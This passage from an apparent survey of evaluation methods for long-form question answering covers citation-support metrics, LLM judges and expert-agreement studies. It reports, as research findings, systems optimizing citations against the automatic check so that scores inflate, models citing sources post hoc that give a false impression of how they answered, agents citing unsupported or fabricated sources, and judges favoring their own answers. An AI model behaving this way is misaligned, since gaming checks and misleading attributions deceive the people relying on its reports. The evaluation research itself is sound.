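| Net margin rose from 12% to 15% in 2024 | 7 | Both margins, in a five-year summary | No | Yes |
| Lower shipping costs caused the rise | 9 | Higher prices caused the rise | Yes | No |

When a program compares the citations with the annotators' choices, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2. Under ALCE's definitions, precision is 2/3 and recall is the same. The two methods disagree about every citation, and the only citation that matches the annotators' choices does not support its statement.

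### FinLFQA's evidence scores

Long and colleagues report these evidence scores for three of their eight models on the development questions:

| Model | Setting | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Post-hoc | 49.0 | 78.1 | 55.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Post-hoc | 49.1 | 69.9 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Post-hoc | 44.9 | 71.3 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o | End-to-end | 46.9 | 75.0 | 53.3 |
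| Mistral Small 24B | End-to-end | 52.9 | 69.3 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | End-to-end | 53.7 | 68.3 | 56.1 |

The best model depends on the measure. GPT-4o finds more of the annotators' paragraphs than any other model in both settings, while Llama 3.3 70B in the end-to-end setting has the highest precision. Llama's lead is small, though, and on the test questions Mistral Small's precision is higher, at 57.1 to Llama's 55.0.

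The LLM judge's evidence scores rank the end-to-end models in a different order, with GPT-4o at 4.6 out of 5, Mistral Small at 4.2 and Llama at 3.9. However, the judge checks whether anything in the reports supports the answer, not whether the cited paragraphs do. The judge is itself GPT-4o, and its evidence scores agreed less closely with experts' than its other scores did.

Long and colleagues appear to calculate F1 for each answer and then average the results. This would explain why the F1 in the table is 55.5, although the harmonic mean of 49.0 and 78.1 is 60.2. Suppose one answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and another has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1. Their F1 scores are 0.67 and 0.40, which average 0.53. Averaging precision and recall first gives 0.625 and 0.75, whose harmonic mean is 0.68. Averaging F1 over answers never gives a higher result than averaging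 precision and recall first, and it gives a lower one when some answers have high precision and others have high recall.

### Valid evidence that annotators did not choose

Financial reports often repeat a figure in a table, in the discussion below it and in a summary. If annotators chose the table and a model cites the summary, the citation counts as an error. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that finds the passages behind claims in scientific manuscripts. The tool found 91% of the passages that annotators had selected, but only 53% of the passages it returned were among them. Some of the other passages may also have been relevant, because annotators selected only the strongest evidence.

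FinLFQA's precision is probably too low for the same reason, but Long and colleagues do not report how many of the unmatched paragraphs support the answer. Some are certainly mistakes, because missing, redundant or invalid evidence was the largest category of error in a sample of 150 GPT-4o outputs, at 25%.

When evidence is matched by paragraph number, a small numbering discrepancy can also change the score. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o cites five paragraphs. The annotators' paragraphs in one company's report are numbered 3 and 4 in the printed list, but 4 and 5 in the explanation next to it. GPT-4o's precision is 2/5 using the list and 3/5 using the explanation.

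### Relevant documents, unsupported claims

The LongEval entry from DS@GT is a real case in which the two methods disagree. The team submitted answers from two pipelines built on Gemma 4 31B and from two stronger models that read all ten documents in full. One of the pipelines, CRAG+CiteFix, filters out weak passages before the model writes and removes unsupported citations afterward. The organizers calculated evidence precision, and the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check what share of each answer's claims the cited documents supported:

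| System | Evidence precision | Claims supported by the cited documents | Claims supported by any of the ten documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking | 1.000 | 0.528 | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.904 | 0.417 | 0.559 |
| Gemma 4 pipeline | 0.766 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 4 with CRAG+CiteFix | 0.692 | 0.758 | 0.784 |

Every document Claude Opus cited was relevant, but the judge found that they supported only about half of its claims. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* concludes that the two stronger models found the right documents but answered mostly from what they had learned in training. The last column supports this, since nearly half of their claims had no support in any of the ten documents. But the team used a single judge and didn't compare its ratings with human ones, and stronger models may write broader statements that are harder to trace to a passage. The two Gemma pipelines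 differed slightly in how often the cited documents supported their claims, but with only 47 questions the difference was not significant.

Another weakness of evidence precision, when reported without recall, is that a system can get a perfect score by citing one obviously relevant document per answer.

### Partial and combined support

Some statements need more than one passage to support them. Suppose a statement compares two companies' margins and cites a passage about each. Neither passage entails the comparison alone, but together they do, so ALCE gives both citations credit. If the answer cites only the passage about the first company, that citation scores 0, even though it supports half of the statement.

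The definition of citation precision can change how models rank. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same answers with ALCE's definition and a revised one. In one setting, the revised definition raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision from 39.5 to 72.3 and moved it from last to fourth among seven models, while Llama 2 7B fell from first to sixth.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives each citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Precision is the total points divided by the number of citations, and recall is the total points divided by the number of sentences. If an answer has three sentences, one with a fully supporting citation, one with a partially supporting citation and one with no citation, its precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5.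 To save money, the assessors judged only the first citation in each sentence, so a sentence that needed two passages could get partial credit at best.

Calculated figures cause a different problem. If one passage gives a net income of $30 million and another gives revenue of $200 million, checking a net margin of 15% requires dividing one by the other. An entailment model that cannot do the division will reject a correct citation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE does not cover questions that require mathematical reasoning. FinLFQA avoids the problem by comparing only paragraph numbers, but its evidence score doesn't show whether the calculation is right.

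### How often are automatic support checks wrong?

ALCE's entailment model agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of judgments about citation recall and 77.6% of those about citation precision. The disagreements largely canceled out in the averages. For ChatGPT's answers to ambiguous factual questions, citation recall was 74.7 using human judgments and 75.3 using ALCE's model.

TREC's three levels of support were harder to agree on. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of NIST's assessors on 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages, and the labels matched in only 56% of cases. The assessors found no support in 35% of the pairs, while GPT-4o found none in 18%. GPT-4o often chose "partial support" where the assessors chose "no support". Even so, the two sets of labels ranked the 45 submissions similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79.

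Some of the disagreement came from human mistakes. Another person rechecked 537 of the disputed pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on about half of them, but with the original assessors on only 31% to 37%. The assessors had sometimes overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as ignoring the last part of a sentence.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight LLM judges on 624 citations from one long report about 25 topics, after altering about 60% of the claims. For example, one claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum but cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the source is relevant but contradicts the claim.

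The judges caught most of the altered claims, from about 86% of the subtlest changes to nearly 100% of the negated claims. Their main error was rejecting 18% to 47% of the good citations. Their F1 scores for identifying supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 with overlapping confidence intervals, so larger or more expensive judges were not clearly better. The test used only one document, and only 18% of its citations were good, so these error rates may not carry over to ordinary reports.

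Newer models can check claims very accurately when they are given the evidence. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on numbers from papers written by AI research agents. Given the most likely evidence for each number, the model accepted 97% of the numbers that the evidence supported, and 89% of all the numbers it accepted were in fact supported. Accepting only numbers that a rule-based checker also accepted raised the 89% to 98% but lowered the 97% to 54%. The paper suggests letting the checker approve what it can and having a language model sort the rest for human review.

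### When systems optimize for the check

An automatic support score becomes less reliable if a system uses it, or a similar score, to select its own citations. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On the ambiguous factual questions, the automatic score rose 8.6 points, from 75.3 to 83.9, while the human score rose 4.6 points, from 74.7 to 79.3.

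*Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports a larger discrepancy. In one TREC 2025 track, filtering out weak citations raised the automatic support score from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, where people judged support, different versions scored from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks had different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable. But a nearly perfect automatic score was to be expected, because the filter worked much like the automatic scoring procedure.

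### Citations added after the answer

A system can also write its answer first and look for sources later. Gao and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT answer from memory and then attaching the most similar passage to each statement. These are the results for ELI5, where "correctness" is the share of three reference claims that the answer contained:

| Method | Correctness | Citation recall |
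|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT reads five passages, then answers with citations | 12.0 | 51.1 |
| ChatGPT answers from memory, then a program adds citations | 18.6 | 15.5 |

The answers from memory contained more of the reference claims but had much worse citations. Many of their statements were correct but did not resemble any of the retrieved passages. A low support score is therefore weak evidence that a statement is false.

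Whether a model sees the sources before it answers may matter more than whether it cites them while writing or afterward. In FinLFQA's post-hoc setting, the model reads the reports, writes its answer, and then adds citations. GPT-4o's evidence precision and recall were slightly higher this way than when it wrote the answer and citations together, but Llama 3.3 70B's precision was lower. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets. Citing afterward covered more statements, while citing during writing was more precise, and retrieval quality mattered most for both.

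A citation can support a statement even if the model did not use the source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. For example, a model may answer from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a document that states the same fact. They estimate that this applied to up to 57% of the citations in their experiment. A reader can still use such a citation to verify the statement, but it gives a false impression of how the model reached its answer. This matters if the reader wants to know whether the model used a particular source, such as a patient's file or a contract.

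### Supported statements can be false

All these checks treat the source as correct. If a company reports a net margin of 15% and later corrects it to 13%, an answer that cites the original report can be fully supported and still be wrong. Wallat and colleagues make the same point about false documents in general. Finding such errors requires checking the claim against other sources, as some measures of claim precision do.

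High averages can also hide a missing citation for the most important fact. In one example, the question is how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cites several documents for the words "novel" and "the choice", but none for "three months".

### Audits of research agents

Research agents search the web many times and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 models on research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that it classes as frontier models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, according to an LLM judge. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, 76.8%. GPT-5.4 had 47.7%, even though 93.7% of its cited pages were relevant.

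The pages supported a smaller share of the agents' claims as the agents searched more. With a limit of 2 tool calls, such as searches, the pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims, but with a limit of 150, they supported 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload. The scoring method may also have contributed, because the judge compared each claim with one source at a time. A model that reads more pages may write more claims that combine several of them, and no single page would support such a claim.

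Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited commercial systems in August 2025 with 303 questions. They measured the share of citations that supported their statements, and the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported:

| Research agent | Accurate citations | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com | 72.3% | 74.6% |
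| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% |

(The paper's text gives 40.3% for Gemini's accurate citations instead of 50.3%.)

You.com's citations were mostly accurate, but three quarters of its relevant statements had no support, so an audit should report both figures. Perplexity's average report had about 30 statements and 6 citations, 3 or 4 of them accurate, but almost none of its relevant statements had any support. These figures are harder to believe, because nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the audit classed as irrelevant to the question. The LLM judge's verdicts on support also correlated at only 0.62 with human labels on a sample of 100.

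Audits can overstate the reliability of citations if they leave out pages that cannot be opened. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded about 15% of the sources for this reason. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. If 10% of a system's citations lead to fabricated addresses and 80% of the rest are accurate, 72% of all its citations are accurate.

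Strict judges, by contrast, understate the share of good citations. In the test by Leung and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini rejected 18% of the good citations and GPT-OSS 120B rejected 47%. Their F1 scores imply that they accepted about 14% and 2% of the bad ones, respectively. If 70% of a system's citations were good, an audit with these error rates would report 62% using GPT-5.4 mini and 38% using GPT-OSS 120B. Percentages from audits with different judges are therefore not comparable. Before publishing a percentage, auditors should have people check a sample of both the accepted and the rejected citations.

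## Which scores agree with expert judges?

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with people's judgments of the same answers. They do this in three main ways, and a metric can do well on one and poorly on another.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of answers to the same question in which the metric gives the higher score to the answer a person judged better. Guessing gives 0.5. Without ties, Kendall's tau is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 0.58 corresponds to a tau of only 0.16.

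A correlation over answers uses ratings instead of choices. People rate each answer, for example from 1 to 5, and researchers calculate how closely the metric's scores follow the ratings.

To compute a correlation over systems, researchers average each system's scores over all the questions and then compare the averages. The correlation is usually much higher this way, as it was for BERTScore on translations, because errors on single answers partly cancel out.

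A metric that is poor at judging single answers can still rank systems well, given enough questions, if its errors are random. Suppose system X gives a better answer than system Y to 70% of questions, and a metric scores the better answer higher in 58% of pairs. The metric will then score X higher on 0.7 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.42, or 53%, of the questions. It would rank Y first about a quarter of the time with 100 questions, but only about 2% of the time with 1,000. If the errors favor one system, for instance because it writes shorter answers, adding questions doesn't remove the bias.

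Experts also disagree with each other, so no metric can always match every expert. If two experts each pick the better answer with probability p, independently of each other, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree on 80% of pairs, p is about 0.89. A perfect metric would therefore match a single expert on about 89% of pairs, and a metric that matches one on 80% is about as good as a second expert.

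### The first test with experts

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law. The experts compared 140 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. In 75 pairs, GPT-3 wrote one answer and a person wrote the other, and in the remaining 65, people wrote both. Each comparison took 15 to 30 minutes.

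These are some of the accuracies on the experts' choices:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| ROUGE | 0.58 |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 0.68 |
| A version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences | 0.69 |
| Another expert | 0.80 |

The figures for ROUGE and BERTScore come from 109 pairs, so they have a margin of error of about 9 points, and both metrics could be no better than guessing. The other methods had 129 pairs because they could also use the history questions, which had no reference answers. Including history probably helped the rule of choosing the longer answer, because the human answers there were much longer than GPT-3's and the experts preferred them 76% of the time.

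Xu and colleagues also tested the methods on comparisons that non-experts had made in two earlier studies, one of ELI5 by Krishna and colleagues and one of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searches the web before it answers. Length was not a reliable guide on these data, where the longer answer was the preferred one between 48% and 61% of the time. ROUGE picked the preferred answer 43% to 53% of the time, and BERTScore 46% to 61%.

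The metric QAFactEval did best on factuality, with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for ROUGE and 0.48 for BERTScore. It answers a set of questions from the response and again from its evidence, then checks whether the replies match. But this result comes from 149 WebGPT pairs, and the crowd workers who judged them mostly decided whether a statement was factual by looking for support in the same kind of evidence. QAFactEval's lead over a model trained on human preferences, which scored 0.65, could also be due to chance. On overall preference, QAFactEval's accuracy was only 0.50 to 0.54, because a response needs more than factual support to be better.

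The experts' written reasons help explain this. In samples of 50 explanations each, experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Experts based their choice on completeness 12 times and crowd workers 6 times, as crowd workers cared more about conciseness and specific details. Both groups most often chose an answer because it was easy to understand, which none of the measures in the earlier sections directly assess.

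For example, one question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. An expert preferred GPT-3's answer, which gave a hormonal and an environmental cause, to a human answer that gave only one theory. The expert also noted that both answers omitted genetics. If the human answer had been the reference, a similarity metric would have penalized GPT-3's answer for the content that made it better.

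Reddit votes were also a weak guide to quality. When people had written both answers, the experts preferred the one with more votes only 62% of the time. ELI5 uses the top-voted replies as references, so some references are probably worse than the answers that researchers score against them.

### Where similarity metrics do agree with people

*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested the metrics on questions from three datasets. WikiEval has factual questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, whose answers should cover each possible meaning. ANTIQUE has open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, many of which ask for reasons, instructions or other people's experiences.

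Annotators rated 2,079 answers from seven models for correctness and informativeness. For each model, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between these ratings and each metric. The averages over the seven models are:

| Metric | WikiEval | ASQA | ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o judge, brief instructions | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
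| GPT-4o judge, detailed instructions | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

(The paper also has a row labeled "Average", but its figures are not the averages of the seven models. They may come from pooling all the answers. For ANTIQUE, that row gives −0.08 for ROUGE-L and −0.24 for BERTScore.)

On WikiEval, ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with people at least as well as the LLM judge did, but the dataset has only 50 questions, so their small lead could be due to chance. On ANTIQUE, both scores were almost unrelated to the human ratings.

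Xian and colleagues attribute the difference to how open the questions are. When a factual question has a fixed answer, good answers must contain mostly the same names and facts, so they resemble the reference, while a bad answer lacks some of these words. ANTIQUE's questions have no fixed answer.

ASQA's questions are factual too, but a good answer must cover several meanings of the question, and the dataset lists a short correct answer for each meaning. A program that searched the text for these short answers had an average correlation of 0.43, more than twice that of ROUGE-L or BERTScore. The program doesn't use a language model, but someone has to write the list of short answers.

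### A harder test with similar answers

In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, with 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons on 15 topics. The English questions came from Reddit and the Chinese ones from exams. Experts checked that each reference answer contained everything needed to answer the question.

The researchers chose pairs that would be hard to separate. The human answers had similar votes or exam marks, and the model answers came from Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had similar rankings at the time. Two annotators judged each pair and could call it a tie. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.65.

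These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over the English and Chinese parts:

| Method | All pairs | Pairs that people did not call a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the longer answer | 47.7 | 49.8 |
| ROUGE-1 | 52.6 | 55.7 |
| BERTScore | 53.3 | 56.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama, a reward model | 54.0 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 63.9 |
| Auto-J, a model trained to judge answers | 59.4 | 63.7 |
| o1-mini, a reasoning model | 60.9 | 65.8 |
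| GPT-5 | 62.5 | – |
| People with doctorates | 79.9 | – |

(A reward model is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use its scores to train other models.)

The similarity metrics beat guessing by only about 6 points when ties were left out. The LLM judges did better, but the best single model in the table was still 17 points below people. Answer length did not help predict the experts' judgments here, which suggests that its success in the 2023 study depended on which answers the experts were comparing.

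The annotators picked out the key information in the reference and checked which answer contained more of it. This method should favor metrics that use the reference, but ROUGE-1 and BERTScore still did poorly. The method also gives no credit to a good answer that makes different points.

The model judges rarely recognized ties. When people called two answers a tie, GPT-4o agreed in only 9% of the English cases and 15% of the Chinese ones, the best results among the seven models tested on this. A developer who counts the wins a judge awards may therefore see differences between two models where people would see none.

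On the Chinese questions, every metric was also less accurate at comparing two answers written by models than two written by people, and DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 14 points. This is a serious limitation because developers mostly use metrics to compare models.

FineSurE, a measure based on single facts, did even worse than ROUGE-1, with an accuracy of 45.4% when GPT-4o did the checking. GPT-4o reached 57.5% when it simply compared the two answers. This is only one result for one measure, but it shows that splitting an answer into facts doesn't guarantee better agreement with people.

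Model judges can make basic mistakes. One question asks why swear words exist. The reference answer explains that English speakers came to see the Germanic words of the lower classes as crude, and that breaking a taboo feels good. GPT-4o chose an answer about how swearing communicates what polite words cannot. It rejected the answer about class differences and taboo, writing that the reference was not mainly about class. The annotators disagreed.

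Fan, Ling and colleagues also ran six language models on the expert comparisons from 2023, and the models' accuracy ranged from 66% to 74%. GPT-5 reached 69%, about the same as always choosing the longer answer. The dataset is too small to rank the six models, but the results show how much a judge's measured accuracy depends on the test, since 70% on one set of pairs may be worse than 60% on another.

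### Plant descriptions

Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BLEU*, tested the metrics on a narrow scientific task. They trained Llama models to answer questions about French descriptions of plants, and a biodiversity expert rated 100 answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria. These are the Pearson correlations for three of them:

| Metric | Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
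| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Both metrics correlated weakly with the expert's ratings, more strongly with relevance than with accuracy. They barely correlated with the correct use of botanical terms (at most 0.11).

One question asked for the color of the hairs on the underside of a plant's leaflets, and the reference was "The hairs are white". The model answered that the underside had fairly dense, semi-erect white hairs. The expert gave it full marks for accuracy and completeness, but its ROUGE-L was only 22. Another answer listed the organs in a description but left out the peduncle, the stalk that carries the flowers. It still scored 80 on ROUGE-L and 0.96 on BERTScore.

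The low correlations probably make the metrics look worse than they are. The average accuracy rating was 4.74 out of 5, so nearly all the answers were good and the ratings varied little. The study also had just one expert, and most of the answers were short. Nainia and colleagues warn that false answers can get high scores, but none of their three printed examples shows this. The examples show correct answers with low scores and a nearly complete answer with a high score.

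### The case for similarity metrics

ROUGE-L and BERTScore give the same answer the same score every time, as long as researchers publish their settings. Anyone can run them on an ordinary computer and trace a score to particular words. When a language model grades the answers instead, its scores can change with its settings, and a company may update or withdraw the model.

ROUGE-L is also cheap, though this is a smaller advantage than it used to be. Fan, Ling and colleagues paid about $41 for GPT-4o to judge all 7,323 comparisons, or roughly half a cent each. Their human annotators cost much more, at $2 per question, which covered four to six comparisons. ROUGE-L still costs almost nothing and can score millions of answers during training.

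The metrics are most useful when the question largely determines what a good answer contains. The WikiEval results and the earlier results for translation and summaries of German documents support this. The metrics can also help detect faults. For example, if a system's average score falls to the random floor after an update, the system may be returning answers to the wrong questions.

### How well do LLM judges agree with experts?

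Most of the finer measures use language models for several steps, such as splitting answers into claims and grading them against rubrics. Each step needs to be compared with human judgments separately, because a model may do one well and another badly.

High scores on general benchmarks are no substitute for comparisons with expert judges. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of 11 tasks, which included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models in that round, Claude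 Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They also note that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Because these tests had models do the work rather than judge it, the results are only indirect evidence about LLM judges.

In FinLFQA, GPT-4o judged whole answers on three criteria. To check it, two annotators with finance backgrounds rated 50 randomly chosen answers on the same criteria. Long and colleagues report these Pearson correlations, and the last column gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for a sample of this size:

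| Criterion | Correlation with the annotators | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.812 | 0.69 to 0.89 |
| Numerical correctness | 0.807 | 0.68 to 0.89 |
| Support from the reports | 0.630 | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| Total score | 0.853 | 0.75 to 0.91 |

These results are good for accuracy and numbers. The judge is clearly less reliable on support, where the true correlation may be below 0.5. Support is difficult to score because the judge has to compare each statement with about 40 paragraphs.

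The check does not rule out bias toward the judge's own answers. GPT-4o also graded itself and came first. If it added half a point to the total of every answer it had written, its average would rise by half a point, but the correlation with the annotators would hardly change, because it depends mostly on the large differences between good and bad answers.

GPT-4o's highest average was 13.7 out of 15, and Phi-4 reached 13.0, so a half-point bonus would account for most of the gap. It could not explain GPT-4o's much larger lead over Llama 3.2 3B. To measure the bias, researchers would need to compare the judge's scores with the annotators' scores separately for each model.

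### Length

A longer answer may be more complete, so a judge that scores longer answers higher is biased only to the extent that it favors length more than people do.

Xian and colleagues sorted the answers to each dataset into five groups by length. On ANTIQUE, the LLM judges' scores rose with length more steeply than the human ratings did. On the other two datasets, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 seldom gave long answers very low scores. (The paper's introduction says that LLM judges have no significant length bias, but its results and conclusion report one.)

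In RECOM, ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers got longer, while the LLM judges favored longer answers. Replacing a similarity metric with an LLM judge can therefore reverse the effect of length instead of removing it. Developers can check for this by comparing the average length of each model's answers, or by having people judge a sample of pairs where the LLM judge preferred the longer answer.

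### Order and settings

A judge comparing two answers may favor one because of its position, such as when it comes first. The usual check is to run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. If a judge always picked the first answer, its verdict would change on every pair, and no win would count.

Judges that score one answer at a time, as in FinLFQA, don't have this problem, but the order of their instructions can matter. Xian and colleagues wrote a new prompt with four parts (the task, a description of the data, the output format and the grading criteria) and tried the parts in five orders. Averaged over the seven models' answers, the new prompt improved Kendall's tau with the human ratings by 0.09 to 0.12, so the order made little difference. On GPT-3.5's answers, however, the gain ranged from 0.12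 to 0.28.

Randomness in the judge's output affects the ranking most when the models' scores are close. A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's output is. When the researchers raised the judge's temperature from 0 to 0.3, GPT-4o fell from fourth to sixth place among ten models on WikiEval. At 0.7, it rose to second. On ASQA, where the models' scores were much further apart, the ranking did not change.

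### Judges that prefer their own answers

On ASQA, Xian and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 judge each other's answers and their own. Gemini's answers beat GPT-4o's in 47% of comparisons when Gemini was the judge, but in 26% when Claude was the neutral judge. Against Claude's answers, Gemini's won 39% of comparisons with Gemini as judge and 16% with GPT-4o as judge. GPT-4o and Claude also favored their own answers.

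The bias changed the size of the gaps, but all three judges ranked the models in the same order, with Claude first. The researchers therefore recommend comparing rankings instead of scores and using more than one judge. Rankings are safer here because the models' scores on ASQA were far apart. A bias that changes a win rate by 20 points could easily reverse the order of two similar models.

Better models do not seem to have solved the problem of self-preference. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

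A judge from a different company than the models it grades avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Combining the verdicts of several judges can also correct individual errors if the judges make different mistakes. On the English part of LFQA-E, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B were each right more than 60% of the time, but their verdicts agreed hardly more than chance (kappa 0.06). If three judges were each right on 62% of pairs and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be right on 68%. On the Chinese part, the same two judges had a kappa of 0.50, so they shared more of their mistakes and a vote would help less.

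### One overall score or separate criteria?

Xu and colleagues argue that a single overall score for a long answer is not meaningful. Their experts often disagreed about which answer was better because they valued different qualities, not because one of them had made a mistake.

Two experts can even agree on every criterion and still prefer different answers. Suppose both give these ratings:

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Overall, if accuracy counts for 70% | Overall, if both count equally |
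|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 5 | 2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Answer Y | 3 | 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The expert who cares more about accuracy prefers X, and the other prefers Y. A metric trained only on their overall choices would be learning from contradictory data, although the two experts agree on the strengths and weaknesses of each answer.

The criteria are related but not interchangeable. In the botanical study, the expert's ratings for accuracy and completeness had a correlation of 0.52. Fluency had a correlation of 0.35 with accuracy and 0.17 with completeness, so a well-written answer was not much more likely to be complete.

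Judges also seem to do better when they have clear criteria. In the experiment with nine prompts, the full prompt defined accuracy and informativeness separately and described each score from 1 to 5. This prompt improved Kendall's tau by 0.12 on average, but by only 0.05 without the criteria. Detailed instructions also raised the judge's correlation with human judgments on ASQA and ANTIQUE, but on WikiEval brief instructions worked about as well.

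Separate scores make it harder to choose one model, which developers eventually have to do. They can combine the scores, but they should choose the weights before they see the results and publish the separate scores too. FinLFQA's total gives accuracy, numbers and support equal weight, so a third of it comes from the criterion on which the judge agreed least with the annotators. A reader who sees only the total can't tell when a model's lead depends on that criterion.
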